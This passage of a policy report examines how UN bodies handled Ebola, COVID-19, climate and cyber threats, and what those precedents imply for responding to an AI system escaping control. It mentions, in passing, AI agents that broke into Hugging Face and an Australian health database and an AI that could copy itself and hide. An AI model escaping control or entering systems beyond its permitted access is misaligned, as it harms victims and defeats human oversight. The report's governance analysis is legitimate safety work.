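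Both governments were responsible for the delay. The WHO was one problem, but the United States and Russia also feared that a ceasefire would hamper their military operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The final text exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida and other groups that the Council had designated as terrorist (United Nations, *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal*, 2020). It did not name the WHO, but it cited a General Assembly resolution that praised the organisation's work.

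The Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after the appeal. One member told UN News (2020) that the vote was "a very strong signal of unity". The General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on the pandemic within ten days of the appeal.

Pavone argues that the veto does not apply to recommendations, so France and Tunisia could have kept a reference to the WHO and let the United States vote against it. Council practice contradicts this argument. In 2021 Russia vetoed a draft on climate change that contained no binding orders.

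In February 2021, after President Biden had reversed the American withdrawal from the WHO, the Council returned to COVID-19. In resolution 2565, described in PeaceRep's *Breathing Space*, it demanded pauses in fighting so that people in war zones could be vaccinated.

### "Constitutes a threat" and "likely to endanger"

The Council said that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa "constitutes a threat" to international peace and security, meaning that the threat already existed. This is the language of Article 39, the provision that opens the Council's binding powers. The Council said that COVID-19 was "likely to endanger" international peace and security, meaning that it might become a threat. That phrase comes from Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes.

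Pavone concludes that resolution 2532 was only a recommendation. He thinks a finding under Article 39 would have been better, because the Council could then have threatened measures against parties that kept fighting. Other lawyers could reply that the Council "demanded" a ceasefire, a verb it tends to reserve for binding texts. In practice the wording mattered less than the legal debate suggests, because the Council did not threaten anyone with sanctions over Ebola either.

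The Council called Ebola a threat when it had killed fewer than 3,000 people in West Africa, but used a weaker phrase for COVID-19 in July 2020, when it had killed about half a million. Unlike with COVID-19, no permanent member had to defend its own conduct in the Ebola epidemic. If the Council ever has to describe an AI accident, its wording will probably depend as much on which country's company caused it as on how much harm it did.

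### Whether the ceasefire resolutions changed anything

The response to Guterres's appeal was limited, and most of it came before the Council acted. In May, ACLED (2020), which collects data on armed conflict, looked at 43 countries with significant organised violence. At least one armed group or government had welcomed the appeal or declared a ceasefire in only ten of them.

*Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021) counted 25 ceasefires in 17 countries over the first year. Nineteen were unilateral, and about half mentioned COVID-19. Some would probably have happened anyway, such as the Eid truces in Afghanistan and a ceasefire in Ukraine that came out of existing talks. Nobody had comparable figures for earlier years, so the researchers could not say whether 2020 produced more ceasefires than usual.

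The delay probably did some damage. In Colombia the National Liberation Army, a rebel group, declared a one-month ceasefire on 29 March and let it expire at the end of April, two months before the Council voted. Communist rebels in the Philippines resumed operations after 26 days. Wise and colleagues found that resolution 2532 restored some momentum that soon faded. In August Guterres told the Council that in many cases the pandemic had not led the parties to stop fighting, according to the Parliament of Australia's *UN call for global ceasefires amidst COVID-19*. The next month Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

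A faster resolution might have prolonged a few truces, but it probably would not have stopped the largest wars. International Crisis Group's *The World's Conflicts Didn't Take a Pandemic Break* (2023) reports that studies over three years found little correlation between the spread of COVID-19 and patterns of conflict. One reason was that the disease did not kill or disable enough fighters to stop armies.

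Resolution 2565 sensibly called for something more specific. Research cited by Wise and colleagues found that earlier truces for polio vaccination worked best when negotiators kept them separate from wider peace efforts. But according to the Crisis Group's review of the two years after the resolution, the ceasefire idea had only a brief impact.

### The climate draft that Russia vetoed

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a modest Council resolution. It would have made climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies, and it asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years. It imposed no sanctions and set no limits on emissions. More than 110 states co-sponsored it.

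On 13 December twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. He also feared it would give the Council a pretext to intervene in almost any country. India argued that climate change belonged in the UN climate convention, where every state has a say, and that rich countries should first provide the money they had promised.

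Nebenzia's fear of intervention seems exaggerated for a text that mostly asked for analysis, though members could have cited it later to justify stronger action. India had the better argument, because nearly every state already belongs to the climate convention. No comparable treaty covers loss of control over AI, so the Council could not leave that subject to a body already responsible for it.

The United States, another permanent member, had also resisted. In 2020 Germany prepared a similar draft but did not put it to a vote because the Trump administration opposed it. Russia and the United States have since raised similar objections to international action on AI.

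### How AI compares

In September 2014 Council members could see how many people had Ebola, where they were and how fast the number was growing. AI has not yet caused a harm that visibly spreads in this way. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 had victims and left detailed logs, but they killed nobody, and the best-documented one ended within five days. An escaped AI system could copy itself much faster than a virus spreads, and it might hide while doing so. Security Council Report warns that the risks of new technologies may become fully visible only after the technologies are in wide use, when they are harder to contain.

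AI also lacks an equivalent of the WHO. When the Council met on Ebola, the WHO had already declared an emergency and published a plan, and binding health regulations required governments to report serious outbreaks. The Council could endorse that work without its ambassadors having to understand virology. The Scientific Panel can summarise research on AI, but no UN treaty obliges anyone to report AI accidents to it, and it has no response teams. Creating an agency would help only if the permanent members trusted it. In 2020 the United States refused to let the Council name the WHO, and it is unlikely to be more willing to accept a reference to the AI organisation that China has set up in Shanghai.

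The three West African presidents asked for help, which made it easy for other governments to agree. If a frontier AI system escaped, the accident would most likely start in the United States or China, and neither would readily invite foreign engineers into its companies' data centres. The request would have to come from other countries that suffered the effects. Australia was in that position on a small scale in 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government database. A state whose hospitals or power stations had stopped working would have a much stronger reason to ask. An AI accident could therefore lead to a request for help, as Ebola did, but only if the damage crossed a border and the victims knew the cause.

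COVID-19 and climate change are closer precedents for AI than Ebola is, mainly because of where the danger comes from. No permanent member had to defend itself over Ebola or HIV. But COVID-19 first appeared in China, and the argument over blame delayed a resolution that did not even discuss the virus's origin. The permanent members also include some of the largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and the companies building the most capable AI systems are in two countries that hold vetoes.

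AI is also harder for the Council to address than COVID-19 because, unlike the virus, AI is something states want to keep. The permanent members provided money and medical staff to fight Ebola, but they could lose an advantage over each other by restraining AI.

A response to an AI escape could be easier to organize than the global ceasefire because fewer parties might need to cooperate. Guterres needed governments and rebel groups in dozens of wars to stop fighting, and many of them had little to gain from doing so. In the first days after an AI escape, a few AI companies, the firms that rent out computing power, and their governments might be able to do most of what was needed.

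The COVID-19 case also suggests how members might reach agreement. China voted for resolution 2532 once the text contained no criticism of China's handling of the outbreak, and the United States voted for it once the text did not name the WHO. A resolution on an AI accident could similarly ask all states to help contain the accident without blaming the country where the system was built. Members could agree on that wording before an accident, when a hundred days of negotiation would do less harm.

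## What the Council could order and what would block it

After finding a threat to the peace, the Security Council could legally order a government to shut down an AI system, cut a data centre off from the internet or admit inspectors. It could also require every state to regulate AI companies, just as it required states to act against terrorist financing in 2001 and the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2004. But the United States and China host most of the leading companies, and either can veto such an order. In 2026 they made arrangements outside the UN for AI accidents.

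### From a call for restraint to the use of force

The Council's mildest option is to call for restraint, which needs no finding under Article 39. It could ask a government to pause a dangerous system, warn affected countries and share what its engineers know. The government could refuse, but if it already wanted to restrain a company, it could cite the request to build support at home. A permanent member could veto even this request.

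Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which are meant to stop a situation from getting worse without prejudging anyone's rights or claims. In August 1990, on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council cited Articles 39 and 40 when it demanded that Iraq withdraw. After an AI accident, members could require the host government to make the company switch off the system, keep its logs and copies of the model, and let its engineers talk to other affected countries. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 40 measures are always binding, because the article only says "call upon". To make the order clearly binding, members would need to use firmer words such as "demands" or "decides".

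Provisional measures would probably suit loss of control best. The host government could accept them without admitting fault, and the company could restart the system if it turned out to be harmless. Article 40 also requires the Council to take account of any failure to comply, which would help members who later wanted sanctions.

Article 41 covers sanctions and other measures short of armed force. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes interrupting "other means of communication", and Security Council Report says some lawyers cite this phrase to support measures against digital networks. The Council could therefore order all states to make network operators block traffic from particular data centres, or make cloud companies close the accounts that an escaped system was using. Such an order would have to be precise, because hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to stop the system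 would be using the same networks.

The Council could also use Article 41 to pressure a government that refused to cooperate, for example by banning sales of advanced chips to it or freezing a company's assets. Such pressure is slow. The Council first imposed mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1966, and the white minority government held out until 1979. Sanctions might eventually persuade a government to stop tolerating reckless experiments, but they would not contain a system that was already out of control.

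The Council can create inspection bodies too. After the 1991 Gulf War it set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995. Inspection was difficult partly because equipment for growing germs also has ordinary uses. Computers in a data centre have many more, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at them whether they are training a medical model or a dangerous agent. Iraq had also just lost a war. No government that hosts frontier AI is in such a weak position, so inspectors would probably need the host government's consent.

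Article 42 allows force, but the UN has no army, so the Council authorises willing states to act, as it did against Iraq in November 1990. Bombing a data centre would stop an AI system only if it had no copies elsewhere. Security Council Report mentions an argument that the Council could also authorise forcible measures by cyber means. These would be more useful, because a government's hackers could disable copies on servers in several countries. Force is imaginable against a small state that sheltered an escaped system and refused all help, but using it against a nuclear power would risk a catastrophe at least as bad as the one it was meant to prevent.

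### How resolutions 1373 and 1540 bound every state

Most Chapter VII resolutions deal with one crisis, but Resolutions 1373 and 1540 address a form of behaviour wherever it occurs, as the London think tank Chatham House explains. Both resolutions bind all member states, and Article 103 of the Charter gives the duties they impose priority over duties under other treaties.

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report to a new committee within 90 days. But the Council did not define terrorism, so governments applied their own definitions, and some used them against political opponents. A resolution on AI that did not define a dangerous system would invite similar abuse.

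Resolution 1540 took longer. President George W. Bush called for it at the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the United States circulated a draft to the other permanent members in December 2003, and the five debated it for months before the elected members joined in. Existing treaties covered governments' weapons programmes but were much weaker on private sellers. At the time, investigators were uncovering a network around the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan that had sold nuclear technology to several countries.

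The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to the peace. It tells states not to help non-state actors obtain such weapons, to outlaw and punish attempts to do so, and to guard related materials and control their export. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes these as binding obligations to adopt legislation. The Council required "appropriate effective" measures but left the details to each government.

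A committee of Council members collects reports from states on what they have done. The first reports were due in October 2004. By April 2006, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. By late 2022, when the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, only about eight of the 193 UN members had sent nothing. That is a good record for a UN reporting duty, but it took nearly two decades, and the reports mostly show whether laws exist. The committee does not inspect laboratories or punish states, and a government can report an export-control law that it hardly enforces.

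Many governments objected to the way the Council made these rules. States normally choose whether to join a treaty, but here fifteen governments were writing general law for 191. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that most delegations that spoke before the vote agreed that the subject was important, and that most also had reservations about the Council legislating. Pakistan, then an elected member, was among the critics but voted in favour.

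The objection would be politically stronger for AI, because the permanent members would be writing rules for an industry that their own companies dominate. Other governments could reasonably suspect them of protecting that lead.

### What an AI version could require

Morocco suggested in 2025 that the Council use resolution 1540 as a model for keeping AI away from non-state groups. The right-hand column below extends the idea to the companies that states host. This extension is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

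| What resolution 1540 requires of states | What a resolution on frontier AI could require |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction. | Give no money, chips or computing power to developers who evade national safety rules. |
| Outlaw such attempts and enforce the law. | Make it a crime to train or run the most capable systems without a licence. |
| Account for and guard related materials. | Register the largest computing centres and protect model weights from theft. |
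| Control borders and exports. | Stop transfers of chips and model weights to unlicensed developers. |
| Report to a Council committee. | Report on national rules, and notify affected states of serious incidents. |

A licensed company could lose control of an AI system, so the licence conditions would matter more than the ban on unlicensed work. Governments might require outside testing, properly isolated test environments and a rehearsed shutdown procedure. If the Council left these conditions to each state, as it did in 2004, some governments could grant licences without seriously examining the company.

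The 2004 model has another gap. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the nuclear powers did not have to outlaw their own arsenals. An AI resolution with the same definition would not cover a military laboratory, and a company might escape it by getting its government's approval.

Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI models. The "related materials" that states must control include technology on national control lists that could help someone design or produce weapons of mass destruction. A government that put the weights of a capable biology model on its list could argue that the resolution required it to guard them. This reading would need no new Council vote, but it would cover only the misuse of AI to design or produce such weapons.

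### Objections to using the Council, and the replies

The veto is the most obvious problem, since the United States and China are unlikely to vote for sanctions against their own companies. Supporters of a Council role reply that any measure that passed would have the consent of the states that matter most. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris, so four of the five permanent members host significant AI companies. An agreement among those four would cover nearly all frontier development, far more than a treaty signed by 150 other countries.

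That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make one more likely. A text that all five permanent members could accept might well leave their most valuable AI work unrestricted.

The weakest objection seems to be that the Council addresses states, while companies build the systems. Banks are private too, and governments made them freeze accounts under resolution 1373. The American and Chinese governments can both control their AI industries when they choose to. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A company could still move to a more lenient country, but a duty binding every state would make this harder.

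Verification is harder. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre with many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so satellite images, utility records and chip makers' sales records can help reveal it. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to check than a rule about how a system behaves. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, and running a stolen copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. Inspectors also cannot tell from counting chips whether the people in charge of a system could stop it.

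Monitors need political protection as well as technical skill. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009, and that one vote ended the panel. The Council could protect AI inspectors by giving them a mandate with no expiry date, because a permanent member would then need nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members to remove them.

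Critics also call the Council slow and unrepresentative. It can act quickly when the permanent members agree, as it did in September 2001, but it took a hundred days to support a ceasefire during COVID-19. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. Members can let other states speak before a vote, as they did over resolution 1540, but those states still cannot vote, and more consultation takes more time. The sensible compromise is to consult widely on general rules well before an accident and keep quick decisions for emergencies, with an expiry date on any emergency order to a company.

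### Ways round a veto

If a veto stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures under its 1950 resolution "Uniting for Peace". Either a majority of UN members or nine Council members can call an emergency special session of the Assembly, and the veto does not apply to the Council's vote. In February 2022 Russia voted against calling a session on its invasion of Ukraine, but the session went ahead, and 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw.

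Russia stayed, which shows the procedure's main limit. The Assembly can only recommend action, though its recommendations can include economic measures. In May 1951, during the Korean War, it asked states not to send arms, oil or other strategic goods to China and North Korea. It could also recommend that states stop selling chips to a reckless developer or block its traffic. Countries that make chips or the machines for producing them, such as the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, could seriously hurt the developer by following such a recommendation. But they depend on the United States for security or on China for trade, so they would have to be very frightened to act against either.

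General Assembly resolution 76/262, from April 2022, is milder. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must convene a debate on the subject within ten working days. China and Russia had to defend their vetoes of new sanctions on North Korea under this rule in June 2022. The debate does not overturn the veto or require the Assembly to adopt anything. Only an actual veto triggers it, so no debate follows if sponsors withdraw a draft on AI because they expect Washington to block it. A small group of states that wanted to put pressure on a permanent member would do better to put the draft to a vote, even if they expected a veto.

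The Council found a better method when it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. It agreed that its old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. An AI resolution could likewise require a company's host government to suspend a system as soon as two technical agencies confirmed that it had escaped, unless the Council decided otherwise. The permanent members would have to accept this in advance, and a government might still refuse to comply. Russia and China, for example, did not recognise the return of the sanctions on Iran.

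### What the United States and China arranged between themselves

The United States and China had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that meeting was a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. In May 2026, before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued for trying again on the grounds that a model built in either country could help someone cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

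China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Semafor, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that he wanted best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". This narrow purpose deals with misuse and is close to the aim of resolution 1540.

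The agenda broadened after that summer's break-ins. Before Xi visited Washington in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the summit produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both for the Chinese side. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

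The governments did not make public what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers only to AI. The difference in terms matters little if officials call each other anyway. The missing definition of an incident matters more, because each government can decide that an embarrassing accident does not count as one.

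On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". These subjects are much more closely related to loss of control than his aims in May were. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

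Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). As an example, Bessent said the next day that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise would reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not cover a civilian system that escapes from a company.

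Both governments also continued to compete. The new American chip restrictions came three days before the summit, and Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, found that China had not publicly set out clear objectives for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. It warned that rivalry could overshadow the shared risks and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to keep talking.

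For an accident that starts in either country, the incident channel is probably more useful than anything the Council has set up, because it connects the two governments best placed to know what happened and to stop it. It does little for other countries. Australia, for example, has no right to hear what passes through the channel, even though an OpenAI agent entered its health database. No independent expert checks what the two governments tell each other, and either president could let the arrangement lapse.

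The Center on International Cooperation thinks deals of this kind might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes. The Iran deal suggests how the Council could help, since governments negotiated it elsewhere and the Council then made parts of it binding. The United States and China could similarly agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how soon it must be reported, then ask the Council to require the same of every state. American opposition to global governance makes this unlikely for now. According to Stan, the United States has asked even the G20 not to govern AI.

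## Why rules for cyberspace were made in the General Assembly

The United States and China can decide what to tell each other about AI accidents, but other countries will want rules that protect them too. Cyberspace is the closest example of how the UN makes such rules. Since 1998, governments have discussed state conduct in cyberspace mainly in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security, where every member state has a seat. They have agreed on principles, voluntary norms and a list of emergency contacts, but not on any binding rules.

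### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia introduced the first resolution on information security, 53/70, in 1998. In it, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, and it has kept the item on its agenda ever since. The request imposed no obligations on governments. Russia was presenting computer networks as an arms-control problem, and there was no particular attack for the Security Council to take up instead.

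The Assembly then turned to small groups of government experts, six of which met between 2004 and 2021. The first had 15 members and ended in 2005 without an agreed report. In 2013 a later group agreed that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. Another group agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in 2015.

The next group failed in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how the law applies, including whether a state may use force in self-defence against a cyberattack. Cuba's expert publicly objected that language on self-defence would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations.

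In 2018 the United States and Russia proposed competing resolutions, and the Assembly adopted both. The American one created a sixth expert group, and the Russian one created an open-ended working group that any member state could join. Security Council Report found that their mandates were broadly similar, so from 2019 to 2021 diplomats discussed much the same questions in two places. The First Committee approved two more competing drafts in 2020, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament Measures*. Both bodies still reached consensus reports in 2021, which limited the damage from the rivalry. Governments then continued with a single working group, chaired by Singapore.

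On 11 July 2025 the working group agreed to create a permanent forum, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism for short (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 1 December 2025 (Global Partners Digital, *UN Cyber Processes*). The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with annual meetings for four years and a review conference in the fifth.

A permanent forum saves delegates the time they used to spend negotiating its replacement. But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the old deadlines also forced states to agree on texts before a session ended. The review conference can change how the Mechanism works, but the Mechanism will continue whatever the outcome, so a government that wants to delay has less to lose.

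### The Mechanism's first year

Delegates met in March 2026 to organise the work and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair. Russia immediately disputed how she had been nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Iran and Russia also wanted to change the agenda, and López had to settle it in private consultations over the following months.

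The first substantive session took place from 20 to 24 July. On the opening day, delegates adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. López named Australia and Egypt to lead a thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on helping states build their defences. Most delegations welcomed the choices, but Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who thought all member states should have made the appointments, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

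By the end of the week delegates had made 324 statements. López, the chair, promised to preserve consensus but said it could not become "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal", according to a transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). She was asking for flexibility in organising the thematic groups, which were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. It is not a good sign that she had to ask for this before anyone had proposed a rule.

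EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks, respond to attacks or study them.

The July session opened a week after OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face. According to UNIDIR, delegates discussed AI mainly as a "force multiplier" that finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers. In each case, a person uses AI against someone else. There were also requests not to duplicate the UN's other talks on AI. That is reasonable for most AI policy, but it could mean that no UN body deals with an escaped agent, if each assumes that another is doing so.

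### What states agreed on and what they left out

All five permanent members accept that the Charter applies in cyberspace, but they disagree about whether a cyber operation can amount to an armed attack. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that it can if its effects are as severe as those of conventional weapons. American lawyers have given the examples of causing a nuclear meltdown or opening a dam above a populated area. China wants states to handle the question "with prudence", and Russia denies that there is any consensus on it. The permanent members might well disagree, then, about whether a particular cyber operation was an armed attack.

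The eleven norms are voluntary. They include not damaging another state's critical infrastructure and helping a state whose infrastructure is under attack. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement. Other governments could cite the norms when they condemned such attacks, but the norms gave them no way to stop the attacks.

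The contact directory is more practical. It lists the officials whom other governments should call during a serious incident. By January 2026, 121 states had named contacts, leaving 72 UN members without one in the directory. The directory does not oblige the listed officials to answer honestly.

Russia and China have long wanted binding rules. In 2023 Russia proposed a UN convention with a verification mechanism, and it pressed for legally binding agreements again in July 2026, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Other states think current law is adequate and want governments to follow existing norms. Western governments have some reason for caution, because Russia and others define "information security" to include control over online content. Still, Russia has been among the countries keenest on a treaty, although it has also been the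 most opposed to Council action on cyberspace.

The Assembly can produce binding rules on computers when the target is criminals. It adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, five years after deciding to negotiate one, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Governments found it easier to agree on limits for individuals than for their own intelligence services. In negotiating an AI treaty, they might likewise agree early on misuse by criminals but agree on little about the systems they most want to build.

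States also did not create a body to decide who had carried out an attack. Each government investigates for itself and chooses whether to accuse anyone. On the last day of the July session, Russia complained of "baseless accusations" about its conduct, and Ukraine replied that countries accuse attackers publicly to register a joint protest. Neither could refer the dispute to an investigator whom both accepted. Because the norms are voluntary, a state that breaks them faces only the penalties that other states choose to impose.

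### The Council's record on cyber threats

The Council has held two high-level open debates on cyber threats. Estonia organised the first in June 2021, and speakers mostly repeated positions they had already taken in the Assembly. The Republic of Korea organised the second in June 2024, and speakers raised more concrete worries, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals. Several states argued that some cyber threats fall within the Council's mandate, while others wanted to leave rule-making to the Assembly.

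Estonia tried to get the Council to agree on a presidential statement as an outcome of the 2021 debate. Its draft expressed concern about malicious uses of digital technology and noted that existing law applies to states' activities. Members generally supported the draft's aims, but Estonia gave up after some objected to the wording on international law or feared that the Council would pre-empt the Assembly. All the permanent members had already accepted in the Assembly that international law applies, so the disagreement was partly about how and where to repeat it.

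The Council has still not adopted a text devoted to cybersecurity. The word appears in only one of its resolutions, Resolution 2341 (2017), on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists.

The Council has given individual attacks little more attention. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack the previous October on its government offices, courts, media and companies, but did not formally request a meeting. Members considered an open briefing but settled on a closed discussion under "any other business" on 5 March. Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. The discussion produced no formal outcome, though it gave the three governments an occasion to make the accusation together.

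Lebanon got a formal Security Council meeting in September 2024, after communication devices exploded across the country and killed and injured many people. It alleged that a cyber operation had set them off. Russia, which argues that the General Assembly should be the main forum for cyber threats, encouraged Lebanon to use the contact directory to find out what had happened. This suggestion was consistent with Russia's position and also practical. Russia has made a similar argument about AI, but no comparable directory exists for AI.

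### Why few states invoke Article 39

Governments often write to the Council about cyberattacks, but Security Council Report found that few of their letters cite Article 39. Even Albania did not cite it in 2022, when it cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on its government's systems. No state in the cases the group examined described the incident as a use of force or an armed attack.

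Rules for cyberspace were made in the General Assembly partly because it is hard to prove who ordered a cyberattack. A government that publicly accuses another could be wrong and start a diplomatic or military crisis. Publishing good evidence can also reveal how an intelligence agency obtained it.

The veto probably matters as much. Georgia was accusing Russia, a permanent member, and Iran has accused Israel of attacks carried out with American support. A government gains little except publicity by requesting a finding that is certain to be vetoed, and it can get publicity from a letter. A failed request could also suggest that the attack was not serious enough to warrant a finding. States with their own hacking programmes may also hold back because they do not want a low threshold applied to them later.

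Evidence might be less of a problem for AI. A company might admit that its system had escaped, as OpenAI did in 2026, so nobody would have to prove which government was behind it. But the permanent members could still use their vetoes, and a government that depended on American or Chinese technology might still prefer to raise the matter privately. Asking the Council to investigate under Article 34 would be a more modest request.

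### How far the precedent fits AI

The cyber talks grew from a group of 15 experts to a forum for all member states. This inclusiveness matters for AI because most countries will use systems they had no part in building. The forum is also permanent, so a diplomat who raises a problem one year can ask about it the next, while the Council's attention to AI has depended on which country held its presidency.

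But the norms of 2015 came 17 years after Russia's resolution. If talks on AI had started with ChatGPT's release in 2022 and moved at the same speed, they would produce voluntary norms in 2039. That comparison is a little unfair, because no expert group met until 2004 and steady progress came only between 2009 and 2015. AI negotiators can also borrow from the cyber texts. Even six years would be slow, however, because AI agents took less time than that to go from laboratory warnings to breaking into real companies.

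A bigger problem is that governments wrote the norms to restrain states, but loss of control over AI is likely to begin with a system that a company built and tested. EU Cyber Direct notes that AI's forms of autonomy strain norms "written for human-directed conduct". The table applies five of the norms to an AI agent that escapes from a company and attacks networks abroad.

| What states should do under the norm | What it would mean for an escaped AI agent |
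|---|---|
| Refrain from digital operations that damage other countries' critical infrastructure | Nothing, if no state launched or supported the operation. |
| Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful digital acts | The host government might have to act once it knew, but a company could keep it uninformed. |
| Protect their own critical infrastructure | Better defences would help, whatever the source of the attack. |
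| Answer requests for help from states whose infrastructure is under malicious attack | The victim could ask for help, but the host might dispute that an accident is "malicious". |
| Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities | Companies could close holes that an agent might use, but need not report the agent itself. |

The norms could therefore help after an escape, but they do little to prevent one. New norms for AI would have to set out what governments should require of companies before a dangerous test. Governments would still make the promises, so the Assembly could adopt such norms without changing how it works.

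An AI forum would need a better way to hear from companies and independent researchers. If it copied the Mechanism's admission rules, a government could exclude, without explaining why, a rival country's laboratory or an organisation that had found faults in the systems of that government's own companies.

Moving from the Council to the Assembly does not necessarily remove the veto either. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any of the 193 members can block a decision. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that progress would slow if states treated consensus as unanimity. The Assembly can vote instead. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections.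 Such a majority can create a forum or request a report, but it cannot make the United States regulate its companies.

Estonia's experience also shows that once the Assembly had a process on cyberspace, Council members could cite it as a reason for the Council to stay out, even though the process had no power to respond to an attack. When they negotiate AI norms in the Assembly, governments that want both bodies involved could avoid this by stating in the text that nothing in it limits the Council's role in an emergency.

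The contact directory is probably the easiest part to reuse. It exists for serious digital incidents, so if an escaped AI agent attacked a state's hospitals, that state could use the directory without waiting for a new agreement. The incident channel, by contrast, connects only Washington and Beijing. Governments could improve the directory for AI by making sure their listed officials know whom to call at each frontier AI company at any hour and have the authority to ask for a system to be shut down.

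## How the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the Council divide the work

The General Assembly organized its work on AI differently from its work on cyberspace. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to study the technology and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it. The Panel has since published the UN's most detailed work on loss of control. But neither body can write binding rules, inspect a company or refer a danger to the Security Council.

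### What the Assembly created

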